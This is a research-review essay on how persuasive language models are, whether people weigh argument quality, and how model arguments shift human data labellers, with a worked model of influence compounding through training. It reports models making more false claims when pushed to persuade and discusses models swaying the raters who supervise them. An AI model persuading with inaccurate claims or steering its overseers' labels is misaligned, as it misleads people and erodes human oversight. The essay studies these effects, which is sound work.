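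A fair test would vary the quality of the argument and hold everything else constant. Suppose researchers want to persuade people that a town should close the road outside a school at drop-off time. One group reads an argument with five accurate figures about collisions on that road. Another reads an argument of the same length and style, from the same source, with five accurate figures about a motorway 30 miles away. If the first argument moves people by 10 points and the second by 2, most of the shift depends on quality. If the second moves them by 9 points, little of the shift does. An experiment that compared the first argument only with no argument would find a 10-point effect in both cases.

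An experiment that compares good and bad arguments has to keep the source the same, because the source can change an argument's effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 talk with 2,144 Americans and correct an economic misconception that each of them held. The correction had 28% less effect on participants who had first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. If the good and bad arguments came from sources with different reputations, researchers could easily mistake the effect of trust for sensitivity to quality.

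Even an ideal reader would not always change their view more after a better argument. Someone who already knows the collision figures has no reason to change their mind when they read them again. Because one person's failure to change their view shows little about how they weigh reasons, the comparison has to be between randomly assigned groups.

### Four substitutes for quality

Researchers rarely vary quality this directly. They usually measure something easier, and each of the common substitutes can mislead.

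The accuracy of a model's claims is relatively easy to check, but it is an imperfect measure of the quality of an argument. An argument against a vaccine might truthfully report that 200 elderly people died in the month after receiving it, while leaving out that about 200 people in a group of that age and size die every month. A good argument can also contain a wrong date that makes no difference to its conclusion.

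Another substitute for argument quality is whether the conclusion is true. This works fairly well for conspiracy theories, where a model that argues against the theory is nearly always right. But someone can argue badly for a true conclusion, for example by saying that the Earth must be round because the Moon is, or carefully for a false one, for example by relying on honest witnesses who mistook an innocent person for the culprit. And for most policy and moral questions, nobody can look up the right answer.

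Experts can catch an omission or an invalid step that a claim-by-claim check would miss, but they don't always agree. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) used 207 online articles, already rated by three professional fact-checkers, to validate an automated fact-checker. The professionals' ratings correlated at 0.62 with one another, where 1 is perfect agreement. Rating an article's accuracy should be easier than judging whether an argument supports its conclusion. In ethics, two experts who start from different principles may each think the other's best argument rests on a false premise.

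Participants' own ratings are the easiest proxy for argument quality to collect, and probably the worst. In the conspiracy experiments, people who talked to the first misleading model rated its arguments as stronger than the debunking model's. People may give a high rating because they agree with the conclusion, learned something or enjoyed the conversation. A high rating also doesn't show that the message changed their minds.

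### More persuasive, less accurate

Researchers have measured only one of these substitutes, accuracy, in very large numbers of conversations. In their 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if an automated fact-checker scored it above 50 out of 100, and 81% of the models' claims met that threshold. But several changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

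| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | +2.3 (average of all models) | −10 to −16 (GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 GPT-4o) |
| Selecting replies with a persuasion reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
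| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

Instructing the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% under other instructions to 62%. The most likely reason is that the model had to find many more facts. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes the explanation that anyone who needs a huge number of facts will eventually run out of good ones and use worse ones.

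If that is right, the false claims are a by-product of making many claims and not the reason the models persuade. The last row of the table supports this, since models given permission to fabricate made more false claims but were no more persuasive. But that test was fairly weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversations with the same number of claims and found no sign that those with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive.

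Among the open models that the researchers trained in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Gains in persuasiveness came with losses in accuracy when someone pushed a given model to persuade, or when a company changed its training for reasons it did not disclose.

The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training made more claims than average, but a smaller share of them were accurate. They averaged 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. Multiplying these averages gives about 15 or 16 accurate claims and six or seven inaccurate ones, compared with roughly five and one. People who talked to the most persuasive models therefore got about three times as much accurate information and seven times as much misinformation. Whether that left them better informed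 depends on what the claims were about, which these totals don't measure.

### Less accurate arguments for the right

In the voter experiments, a model's accuracy depended on which candidate it promoted. Lin and colleagues told the models to stick to facts, but claims supporting Donald Trump scored 22.5 points lower on a 0–100 accuracy scale than claims supporting Kamala Harris. The models promoting right-leaning candidates were also less accurate in Canada and Poland, but by a much smaller margin.

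Lin and colleagues tested in two ways whether the fact-checker, another language model with web search, was biased against the right. On the 207 articles, its ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the professionals' average, higher than the professionals' correlation with one another. The researchers also asked 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans whether they agreed with its evaluations of 80 statements from the American experiment, and on average they agreed with all 80.

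The comparison with professionals is the more convincing of the two, because the Democrats and Republicans saw the automated evaluation before they said whether they agreed with it. The rest of this research gives good reason to think that a model's evaluation can influence its readers. Asking the participants to rate the statements before they saw the evaluation would have avoided this problem.

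Lin and colleagues also gave 12 other models the opening messages of 400 participants and checked the accuracy of the models' first replies. All 12 were less accurate when they argued for Trump, by an average of 49 points. These models did worse than the system in the experiment, which could search the web. But in the Massachusetts experiment on psychedelic drugs, the model was about equally accurate whichever side it argued for. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what models "know", but the experiments don't show where those imbalances come from.

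If inaccuracy made arguments much less persuasive, the right-leaning models should have been at a disadvantage, above all in the United States.

| Election | Accuracy gap against the right-leaning candidate's model | Gain in votes for the left-leaning candidate | Gain in votes for the right-leaning candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.5 points | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Canada | about 5 points | 8.4 | 9.8 |
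| Poland | about 6 points | 9.5 | 6.3 |

The gains are the percentage-point differences in how many people said they would vote for a candidate after talking to that candidate's model instead of the opponent's. Within each country, the uncertainty ranges for the two sides overlap. In the United States, the two sides' gains differed by less than one percentage point despite a very large gap in accuracy, and in Canada the less accurate side gained slightly more. Most of the Canadian accuracy gap came from a version of the model that was told to avoid facts. Without that instruction, the gap was only about 2 points, so Canada is a poor test of whether accuracy helps.

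One result fits the idea that accurate arguments persuade more. The pro-Harris model moved its candidate's opponents further than the pro-Trump model did, though that difference has other possible explanations. The voter experiments are consistent with accuracy making arguments modestly more persuasive, but not with voters reliably discounting false claims.

### Can people tell which claims are false?

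In the 2026 contest between models and expert persuaders, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between these ratings and the proportion of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, so inaccuracy accounted for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in the ratings. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so there were real differences in accuracy for participants to notice.

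Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot, and about as closely associated with persuasion. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion between the 13 groups of models and people, compared with 89% for the total number of claims. If people had been discounting the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion better than the total did.

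These are correlations, and the effects of accurate and inaccurate claims are hard to separate because both tend to come in the same long conversations. Asking people about lying is also not quite the same as asking about accuracy, since someone can notice a mistake and put it down to carelessness. But experiments that randomly assigned a model to argue for or against a conspiracy theory point the same way. The standard GPT-4o made false claims five times as often when it argued for a theory as when it argued against one (22.8% against 4.5%), yet the researchers detected no difference in how far people moved.

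This can happen even to careful people. If a stranger tells you that a 1987 report recorded a certain chemical in rainwater, it's reasonable to believe it to some degree, because you can't check it mid-conversation and most such statements from most sources are roughly true. The mistake is to assume that the model wouldn't have made the same argument if the theory were false. GPT-4o almost always argued for whichever side it was assigned, so the mere fact that it had produced evidence for a conclusion was almost no evidence that the conclusion was true.

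### How much does a large shift reveal?

The size of a shift might still be informative even if its direction is not. The first of those conspiracy experiments included 1,092 people who were unsure about a theory. When the model argued against the theory, 16% of them moved at least 40 points towards its side, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory.

Imagine an observer who knows that a participant moved at least 40 points towards the model's side, but doesn't know which side that was. The likelihood ratio measures how much this should change the observer's mind. It is the probability of seeing such a shift if the model was debunking, divided by the probability of seeing it if the model was misleading:

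0.16 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 2.3.

The observer updates by multiplying their starting odds by this ratio. If the two kinds of conversation were equally common, the odds that the model was debunking rise from 1:1 to 2.3:1, or from a probability of 50% to about 70%. A large shift is therefore moderate evidence that the person heard the accurate side.

But most people didn't shift that far. Smaller shifts, no shift and movement in the wrong direction together made up 84% of the debunking conversations and 93% of the misleading ones, a ratio of 0.9. Seeing one of these outcomes lowers the probability that the conversation was a debunking one only from 50% to about 47%. An observer who guessed "debunking" after every large shift and "misleading" after everything else would be right 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

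The average shift is even less helpful for telling which condition a group was in. It was 12.1 points in one condition and 13.6 in the other, so a group that moved about 13 points could have come from either.

The 70% depends on several assumptions:

- The two kinds of conversation are equally common. If nine in ten were misleading, a large shift would raise the probability of debunking only from 10% to about 20%.
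- The debunking model was on the accurate side, which is nearly always right here.
- People had as much room to move either way. They didn't quite, because the average starting rating was 55. Nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points, and nobody who started below 40 could fall by 40.
- The 40-point threshold, chosen after the fact, is a fair one. A different threshold would give a different ratio.
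- The two percentages are precise. With about 546 people in each group, a rough calculation puts the likelihood ratio anywhere between 1.6 and 3.3.

The unequal room to move is the most troublesome of these, because it could produce more large falls than large rises even if people didn't care about the truth. Repeating the experiment with newer models gave the same pattern, but that doesn't remove a bias built into the starting ratings. It would help to compare the effect of debunking on people who started at 45 with the effect of promotion on people who started at 55, since both groups would have 45 points of room to move in the direction argued for.

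The ratio is also specific to conspiracy theories, where the accurate side often has decades of published evidence. It would be a mistake to apply it to a shift in someone's view of a tax or a moral dilemma.

### The case that people respond to reasons

These findings don't mean that people are indifferent to argument quality. Costello and colleagues cite earlier research in which people distinguished strong arguments from weak ones, including Hugo Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday*, which argues that people are much less gullible than commonly assumed, and a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter. Carpenter tested a prediction of the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion which holds that the quality of an argument matters more when people think about it carefully than when they rely on shortcuts.

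This research comes closer to the ideal test than most experiments with language models, because it compares strong and weak arguments for the same position. But researchers in this tradition commonly choose their strong arguments by asking a separate group of readers which ones they find convincing. If those arguments then persuade more people, the result confirms that readers agree about what sounds convincing, but it doesn't show that the arguments are sound.

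Experiments with language models also offer some support. Conspiracy believers moved much less when the model offered no evidence. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it became much better at debunking conspiracy theories than at promoting them. Part of this difference arose because the model changed sides, so the researchers also compared only the conversations in which it would have complied with either instruction. In those conversations, arguments for the theory still moved people 3.1 points less than arguments against it, with an uncertainty range of 0.1 to 6.1 points.

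That comparison is useful because the claims on the two sides were almost equally accurate, averaging 85.6 out of 100 for promotion and 89.9 for debunking. A model that can't invent evidence has to support a false theory with whatever true facts suit it, and people seem to have found those arguments somewhat less convincing. But the analysis was exploratory, and the lower end of the range is close to zero.

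If people respond to an argument's quality when they think hard about it, encouraging them to think should make good arguments more persuasive and bad ones less so. Argyle and colleagues designed exchanges to encourage this kind of thinking, but they were no more persuasive than a generic message. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the study did not compare good arguments with bad ones. If the model's arguments were of middling quality, more thought would have had little effect on average.

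The evidence is consistent with people responding to how strong an argument appears to them. They want relevant evidence and are less impressed when a persuader offers little of it. But they often can't tell whether the evidence is true or what the persuader has left out. When persuaders are honest, the one with the facts on its side will usually appear to have the stronger argument. A persuader willing to invent facts can remove that advantage, which is why the truth constraint mattered much more for promoting theories than for debunking them.

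Whoever builds or instructs the model is therefore mainly responsible for its accuracy, as Hackenburg and colleagues also say. They add that without the model, people would have heard other political messages, many of which are also selective or misleading. If a leaflet gets a third of its claims wrong, a model that gets a fifth wrong may still be an improvement.

### Moral arguments

A moral argument can't be checked against a known answer, so it is even harder to judge its quality from whether it persuaded someone. In the first experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the deontological and utilitarian models each strengthened the matching inclination by almost the same amount, 0.83 and 0.84 standard deviations.

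If a model can move people just as far towards either of two opposed principles, a shift is equally probable whether the principle it argued for is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the shift doesn't change the odds that the principle is right. Someone who hears that a model convinced 100 people of utilitarianism learns that utilitarianism can be made convincing, but has no more reason than before to believe it. Likewise, a person who notices that their own view has changed has no reason to take the change itself as a sign of progress.

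This argument concerns only whether people moved, and leaves open whether they had good reasons to. There are serious arguments for both principles, and philosophers who have spent years on the question still disagree. Two jurors at the same trial can both reason well and lean towards opposite verdicts if one has heard only the prosecution and the other only the defence.

Shifts in both directions show that people's judgments depend heavily on which arguments they hear, and so on whoever chooses those arguments, but this doesn't prove that people are gullible. A better sign of good reasoning would be whether people who hear both sides reach the same judgment regardless of the order. The study of military cadets couldn't test this, because all the cadets heard the conflicting recommendations in the same order.

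Krügel and colleagues' experiment gives a stronger reason to doubt that the shifts track the quality of the argument. They deleted the reasons from ChatGPT's advice for some participants, who still followed it about as often as those who saw the reasons. The quality of an argument can't have caused the shift in people who never saw one. A less familiar dilemma might give a different result.

The moral experiments described earlier varied which side the model took, or whether it gave reasons. Varying whether the reasons are sound would be a more direct test, and would not require deciding first which moral theory is correct. Suppose a model argues that a doctor should not lie to a patient about her prognosis, because the lie would stop her from making an informed choice between two treatments. The same argument could be used in two versions of the case, one where she still has to choose and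 another where only one treatment exists and she has already had it. The argument's wording, length, fluency and source would be the same in both, but its main reason would apply only to the first.

Each version would need a control group that judged the case without the argument, since people may think lying is worse when a choice depends on it. The test would then compare how far the argument moved people in each version. People who were weighing the reason against the facts should move considerably further in the first version, whatever they think about lying in general. If they moved equally far in both, the quality of the argument would have had little to do with the shift.

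## What happens when people who label training data read a model's arguments?

A model's argument can improve a rater's label by supplying a relevant fact. But if the rater simply adopts the model's verdict, the model's opinion will enter the data as a human one.

### How model output reaches raters

The simplest kind of help a model can give raters is a suggested label, which they can accept or change. The label needn't come with an argument, but in the bridge dilemma, ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much without reasons as with them. Developers can also show raters a critique, in which a model points out faults in an answer, or a debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and the rater chooses between them. And raters can consult a chatbot without telling anyone.

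At least one developer openly allows its raters to consult models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes how Skywork AI collected human preferences to train reward models. Its annotators could use a search engine or many chatbots, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Models also checked the more objective comparisons in batches beforehand, though annotators generally still read the answers. Contested moral questions probably played a small part, because the team prioritized objective and uncontroversial comparisons and discarded any that an annotator couldn't decide.

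One project doesn't show whether raters at other developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, see a model's argument first.

Critiques and debates appear mostly in proposals and experiments. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes showing raters critiques written by a model to help supervise systems whose work is hard for people to check. It also warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the model, which would defeat the purpose of asking a person. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, and researchers have since begun to train models with it. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate more as a way to produce reward labels than as help for a human judge.

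Unapproved use of chatbots is harder to measure. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions. Raters who only choose between two answers have less to write, so they may have less reason to ask a chatbot for help. Some probably still do, and the people running the project won't know what argument the chatbot gave the rater. Blocking copy and paste, showing the questions as images or telling people not to use a model reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Developers may therefore treat some labels as unassisted when the rater had help from a model.

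### Suggested labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how far suggestions change labels on a subjective task. The researchers recruited 410 annotators to identify themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends, in excerpts from group conversations. Most were about health and vaccination in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people labelled each of 200 New York excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

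Some annotators worked alone. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. The crowd's majority decisions included 40% of GPT-4's labels when annotators worked alone and 81% to 87% when they saw the suggestions. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Highlighting the suggestions in advance had the clearest effect on unanimity, with all five annotators agreeing on 38% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 8% when they worked alone.

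Annotators took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. With the suggestions, they felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. Their performance on simple comprehension checks didn't change significantly, so there is no sign that they had stopped reading.

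A change in labels can alter the conclusions people draw from them. Annotators working alone found "basing decisions on data" in four of 200 excerpts, making it the least common personal reason for getting vaccinated. With GPT-4's suggestions, annotators found it in 19. A health department using the second set of labels would get a quite different picture of what had persuaded people.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to score the models. They calculated F1, a common measure that combines precision (the share of the model's labels that the crowd also gave) and recall (the share of the crowd's labels that the model found):

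F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If a model gives ten labels and the crowd gives eight, with six in common, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1, which combines them, is 0.67. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone, and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both calculations, so the increase came entirely from the change in the human labels. The F1 of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way when people saw its suggestions.

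The assisted labels could still be better, since unassisted annotators often disagreed about these themes and a suggestion might have drawn their attention to something they had missed. But if both models had mainly helped people see what was in the text, both groups should have moved towards the same labels. Each assisted crowd matched its own model at 0.79, while the two models matched each other at only 0.62. This looks more like deference, though a more direct test would be to compare the two assisted crowds with each other, or to compare both with the community workers who had written the list of themes and knew what they meant by it.

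Expertise doesn't necessarily protect people from this influence. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to interview transcripts about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's labels already in place. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement with GPT-4 averaged 0.44 when the experts worked alone and 0.72 when they saw its labels. It was higher with the labels for all four transcripts, by 0.09 to 0.48.

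The experts also worked faster, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. One covered a transcript at 330 words a minute, which is faster than most people read. These figures cover only three experts, because a fourth was interrupted, but they suggest that some experts were checking GPT-4's labels instead of deciding for themselves.

In an earlier stage, the experts had drawn up the list of topics. The two who worked without GPT-4's suggestions came up with 27 topics, while the two who had its list ended up with 12, though each expert worked on an assigned transcript. The final list of 20 included five topics that GPT-4 had missed, one of which was policing and surveillance. The experts who had proposed that topic defended it firmly, and it might not have made the list without their unassisted work.

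The effort a correction takes also affects whether people make it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI system's annotations of tables of emissions data. When they had to correct every annotation they marked as wrong, they made fewer corrections and missed more errors, though they also changed fewer annotations that had been right. People who liked AI less were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors. Raters who can finish sooner by accepting a suggestion may do the same on moral questions, where, unlike in this task, there are no agreed correct answers for counting mistakes.

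### Arguments for and against an answer

The suggestions in these experiments were labels without reasons. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested arguments on questions that most people can answer from common sense. One question asked where somebody without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was the bedroom, and GPT-4o argued against it on the grounds that people in many households share one.

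Raters saw each answer with an argument for it, an argument against it or both, and judged how plausible the answer was on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with ratings from an earlier study in which people had seen no argument.

| Argument shown | Right answer, social questions | Wrong answer, social questions | Right answer, general questions | Wrong answer, general questions |
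|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Arguments against right answers lowered those answers' ratings by 1.1 to 1.4 points, equal to 27 to 35 points on a 0–100 scale. On the social questions, the right answer with an argument against it scored slightly lower than the wrong answer with an argument for it (2.72 versus 2.81). Different people rated the two answers, and nobody compared them directly. Still, a model that argued for the wrong side might well have reversed the average preference on questions where people needed no help.

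Oddly, arguments for right answers also lowered those answers' ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that when a model argues that an obvious answer is plausible, readers start to doubt that it is obvious. The raters may also have used the scale a little differently from those in the earlier study used for comparison. That can't be the whole explanation, since arguments for wrong answers raised those answers' ratings.

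Showing raters both arguments didn't restore their original judgments. The gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers shrank from 1.77 points to 0.97 on the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.46 on the general ones. Raters who had known the answer became less sure of it, as if the two arguments deserved similar weight.

### When help makes judgments more accurate

Arguments and evidence are more useful when raters lack knowledge. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind team gave raters an AI assistant for checking facts, and the raters became more accurate. But they relied on the assistant too much when they could see its explanation, confidence and proposed label. Their trust was more appropriate when they saw only the search results and evidence. At least for fact-checking, developers can give raters the information they need without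 giving them a conclusion.

Debates instead give raters two conclusions and the case for each. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges first answered whether a factual claim was true, such as that homemade masks are less effective than surgical ones. They then either questioned two GPT-4o debaters over three rounds or talked to a single GPT-4o adviser, which the researchers randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. The debaters and the adviser had access to relevant sources.

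| Judges and type of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| All judges, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All judges, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream views, single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical views, single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

For judges with mainstream views, the paper's abstract reports a 15.2% improvement, which is the difference between their final scores after a debate and after talking to an adviser. Debate itself raised their accuracy by 6.9 points.

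Judges' changes of mind help to explain why the single adviser didn't improve accuracy. When the adviser argued against a judge's initial answer, 75% of judges who had started out wrong changed their minds, as did 51% of those who had started out right. Judges started out right more often than wrong, so these sessions produced about 71 new mistakes and 62 corrections.

This experiment is good evidence that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side chosen at random. It doesn't show that the arguments helped more than the sources alone would have, because no group read only the sources. The debates also included more model-written text than the conversations with the adviser.

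A larger experiment found a similar pattern, but its evidence that people ended up knowing the answer was weaker. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran several versions with 507 people in total. Each person judged one of ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while with a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

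There were two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. Judges in the debate condition started below that, partly because the researchers had made sure that about half began with a false belief about the topic. A debate that only made people unsure would have raised their accuracy towards 50%. The percentages imply about 92 people in this condition, so the final accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. It may therefore be no better than chance, and it isn't clearly different from the 48.8% after talking to an adviser.

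Combining several people's judgments looked more promising. When Carro and colleagues had judges vote after the debate and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate did not help. A project that asks several raters to label each case might do better by collecting their answers separately.

Earlier debate studies had mixed results, according to Carro and colleagues' review. Debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, it didn't consistently do better than letting judges answer directly. The same difference in access to information may explain why two-sided arguments helped in the COVID-19 experiment but made judgments worse in the commonsense one. The COVID-19 debaters could bring evidence the judges didn't have, while GPT-4o's arguments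 about bedrooms and radios only described circumstances in which an unlikely answer might be right.

A rater labeling a moral question may not know how a medicine works or what a law requires, and a debate could supply that information. If the question already states every relevant fact, the debaters have no facts to add. They can still offer a reason the rater hadn't thought of, but they can also make a clear answer look doubtful.

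### Are raters like survey participants?

Paid raters differ from the people in persuasion experiments in ways that could make them harder to influence. They work from written instructions, get practice and can often ask what to do about difficult cases. Developers may also choose them carefully. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI selected people to label data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI generally turned down applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, and it also scored their written answers to sensitive requests.

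But a test of agreement doesn't measure resistance to argument, because someone who shares the researchers' judgment on sample cases might still follow a model's advice on a new one. Raters also work through many cases, which could tire them and make them more willing to accept help. Or they might see the model make mistakes and become more sceptical, as people seemed to over the ten questions of the quiz with paid human persuaders.

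The strength of a rater's original opinion also matters. Unlike the conspiracy believers, a rater may never have thought about the question before. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels don't express a settled opinion. They found in two datasets that removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100.

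*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. People who miss such a swap may also miss that an argument has changed their opinion. The finding also means that a label given without a model's help isn't always the rater's real view, so an argument could replace a considered judgment or help the rater form one for the first time.

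How much a shift in raters' judgments matters depends on what their labels are for. In the InstructGPT project, the raters stood in for the researchers, so a model's argument would do harm if it led them away from what the researchers wanted. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes this role from two others, in which raters provide evidence or have authority of their own. If labels are evidence about what is right, an argument does harm if it makes them less reliable. If raters are supposed to have a say in how a model behaves, even a well-meant argument is a concern when the developer chooses which side they hear.

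### Better informed or merely moved?

Rahman and colleagues note that training on human approval can reward answers that look good but mislead. Approval can therefore rise without correctness rising. The annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions were more confident and agreed more often, but both would also happen if everybody had simply followed the model. A developer therefore can't assume that greater confidence or agreement means the assisted labels are better.

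When a question has a known answer, a developer can test whether a model's arguments help labelers by checking whether their labels become more accurate. For the test to be fair, the model has to argue for the wrong answer some of the time, as it did in the COVID-19 experiment, because people who blindly follow a model that is always right will also become more accurate.

Moral labels need a different comparison. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help applying for a loan, the chatbot warns him, unasked, that the loan is a bad idea, and raters judge whether it was right to warn him. The relevant facts include the interest rate and how often borrowers fail to repay. Researchers could randomly assign raters to five groups and give everyone the same amount of time.

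| What raters see | Say the warning was right |
|---|---|
| The case alone | 50% |
| The case and the facts | 62% |
| The facts and an argument for the warning | 75% |
| The facts and an argument against it | 45% |
| The facts and both arguments, in random order | 63% |

A project that showed every rater the argument for the warning would record 75% approval, 25 points more than without help. The facts alone account for 12 of those points. The other 13 could come from a good reason that raters hadn't considered, but in this example they disappear when people also hear the other side, so the verdict would depend mostly on which argument the developer chose to show. If approval had stayed near 75% after both arguments, that would suggest the reasons for the warning held up against criticism.

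Even that wouldn't prove that raters had weighed the reasons well, because one argument might simply be better written. Researchers would also need to vary whether the reasons fit the case, as in the test with the doctor and her patient. It would also help to ask raters about a new case to which the same reason applies. Carro and colleagues did something similar for facts by debating one claim and then asking about a related one. Accuracy on the related claims was 58.4%, not significantly better than chance.

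None of the labelling experiments above tested moral judgments in this way. The closest is *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), in which nine people identified the moral values that social media posts about vaccination appealed to. They saw a model's labels and explanations, which they found extremely helpful, and most said a very hard task had become easy. But people can find help useful even when it is wrong, as the COVID-19 judges' experience with a single adviser suggests. Recognising that a post appeals to fairness is also different from deciding whether compulsory vaccination would be fair.

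Telling a model not to take sides may not remove its influence. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) distinguishes directed persuasion from helping people deliberate. It reports that interacting with a language model temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards a personal focus. It also mentions earlier work in which a model questioned annotators' reasoning and left the conclusions to them, though the model still determines which parts of their reasoning are questioned.

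## Could the influence compound through training, and what would limit it?

If a model's arguments shift raters' judgments, the labels that reflect this shift help train the next model. The influence could compound if that next model then generates the arguments raters see in the following round of labelling. How far it compounds depends mainly on how much of each shift the raters retain and on which positions the new model's arguments support.

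### A worked model of the loop

The loop is easier to follow with numbers, all but one of them invented. Suppose raters judge how strongly a chatbot should discourage a user from taking out a high-interest loan, on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters' own opinion, *h*, averages 40. The model argues for a position, *m*, of 80. Each round has three steps:

- Raters read the argument and move a share *s* of the way towards the model, so their labels average *h* + *s*(*m* − *h*).
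- Developers train the next model on those labels, and it takes their average as its new position.
- Most of the raters' shift fades before the next round. They keep a share *r* of it, which moves their own opinion to *h* + *rs*(*m* − *h*).

With *s* = 0.3, the first shift is 12 points, similar to the effect of one dialogue in several of the persuasion experiments. If the raters keep none of it (*r* = 0), the model's position moves from 80 to 52, 43.6 and 41.1, and converges on the raters' 40. The labels lean towards the model in every round, but by less each time, because the model has already moved most of the way to the raters.

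The only measured value is *r* = 0.14, the share of the models' effect on British policy opinions that remained after about ten months. With that value, the raters' views also shift a little.

| Round | Model's position | Raters' own opinion | Average label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 52 |
| 2 | 52 | 41.7 | 44.8 |
| 3 | 44.8 | 42.1 | 42.9 |
| 4 | 42.9 | 42.2 | 42.4 |

They meet at about 42.3, so the raters end 2.3 points from where they began. For any starting gap, the raters' total movement is

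*rs* × starting gap ÷ (1 − *s*(1 − *r*)).

The right value of *r* depends on the kind of judgment and on how soon the next round comes. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the shift in people's value priorities had receded by their next task, which suggests an *r* close to zero. But participants in Lyu and colleagues' study kept 59% to 74% of the shift after two weeks, and raters who kept that much would end 8 to 10 points from where they began. A developer who retrains every few weeks should therefore assume a value well above 14%.

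### When the drift has no natural stop

Now suppose that the arguments push raters 12 points upwards in every round, wherever the raters and the model stand. If raters keep 14% of each push, their own opinion rises by about 1.7 points a round. It reaches 57 after ten rounds, and only the end of the scale would stop it from rising further.

The outcome depends on whether the model's influence weakens as the raters and the model come to agree. A model that argues for its own position of 52 has little effect on raters at 50, but a model instructed to argue for stronger warnings will do so whatever the raters already think. The experiments don't settle which case is more realistic. In Britain, people who disagreed with the model moved further than average, which fits an influence that weakens with agreement. But the researchers had assigned each model a side, and they didn't retrain it on the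 opinions that resulted.

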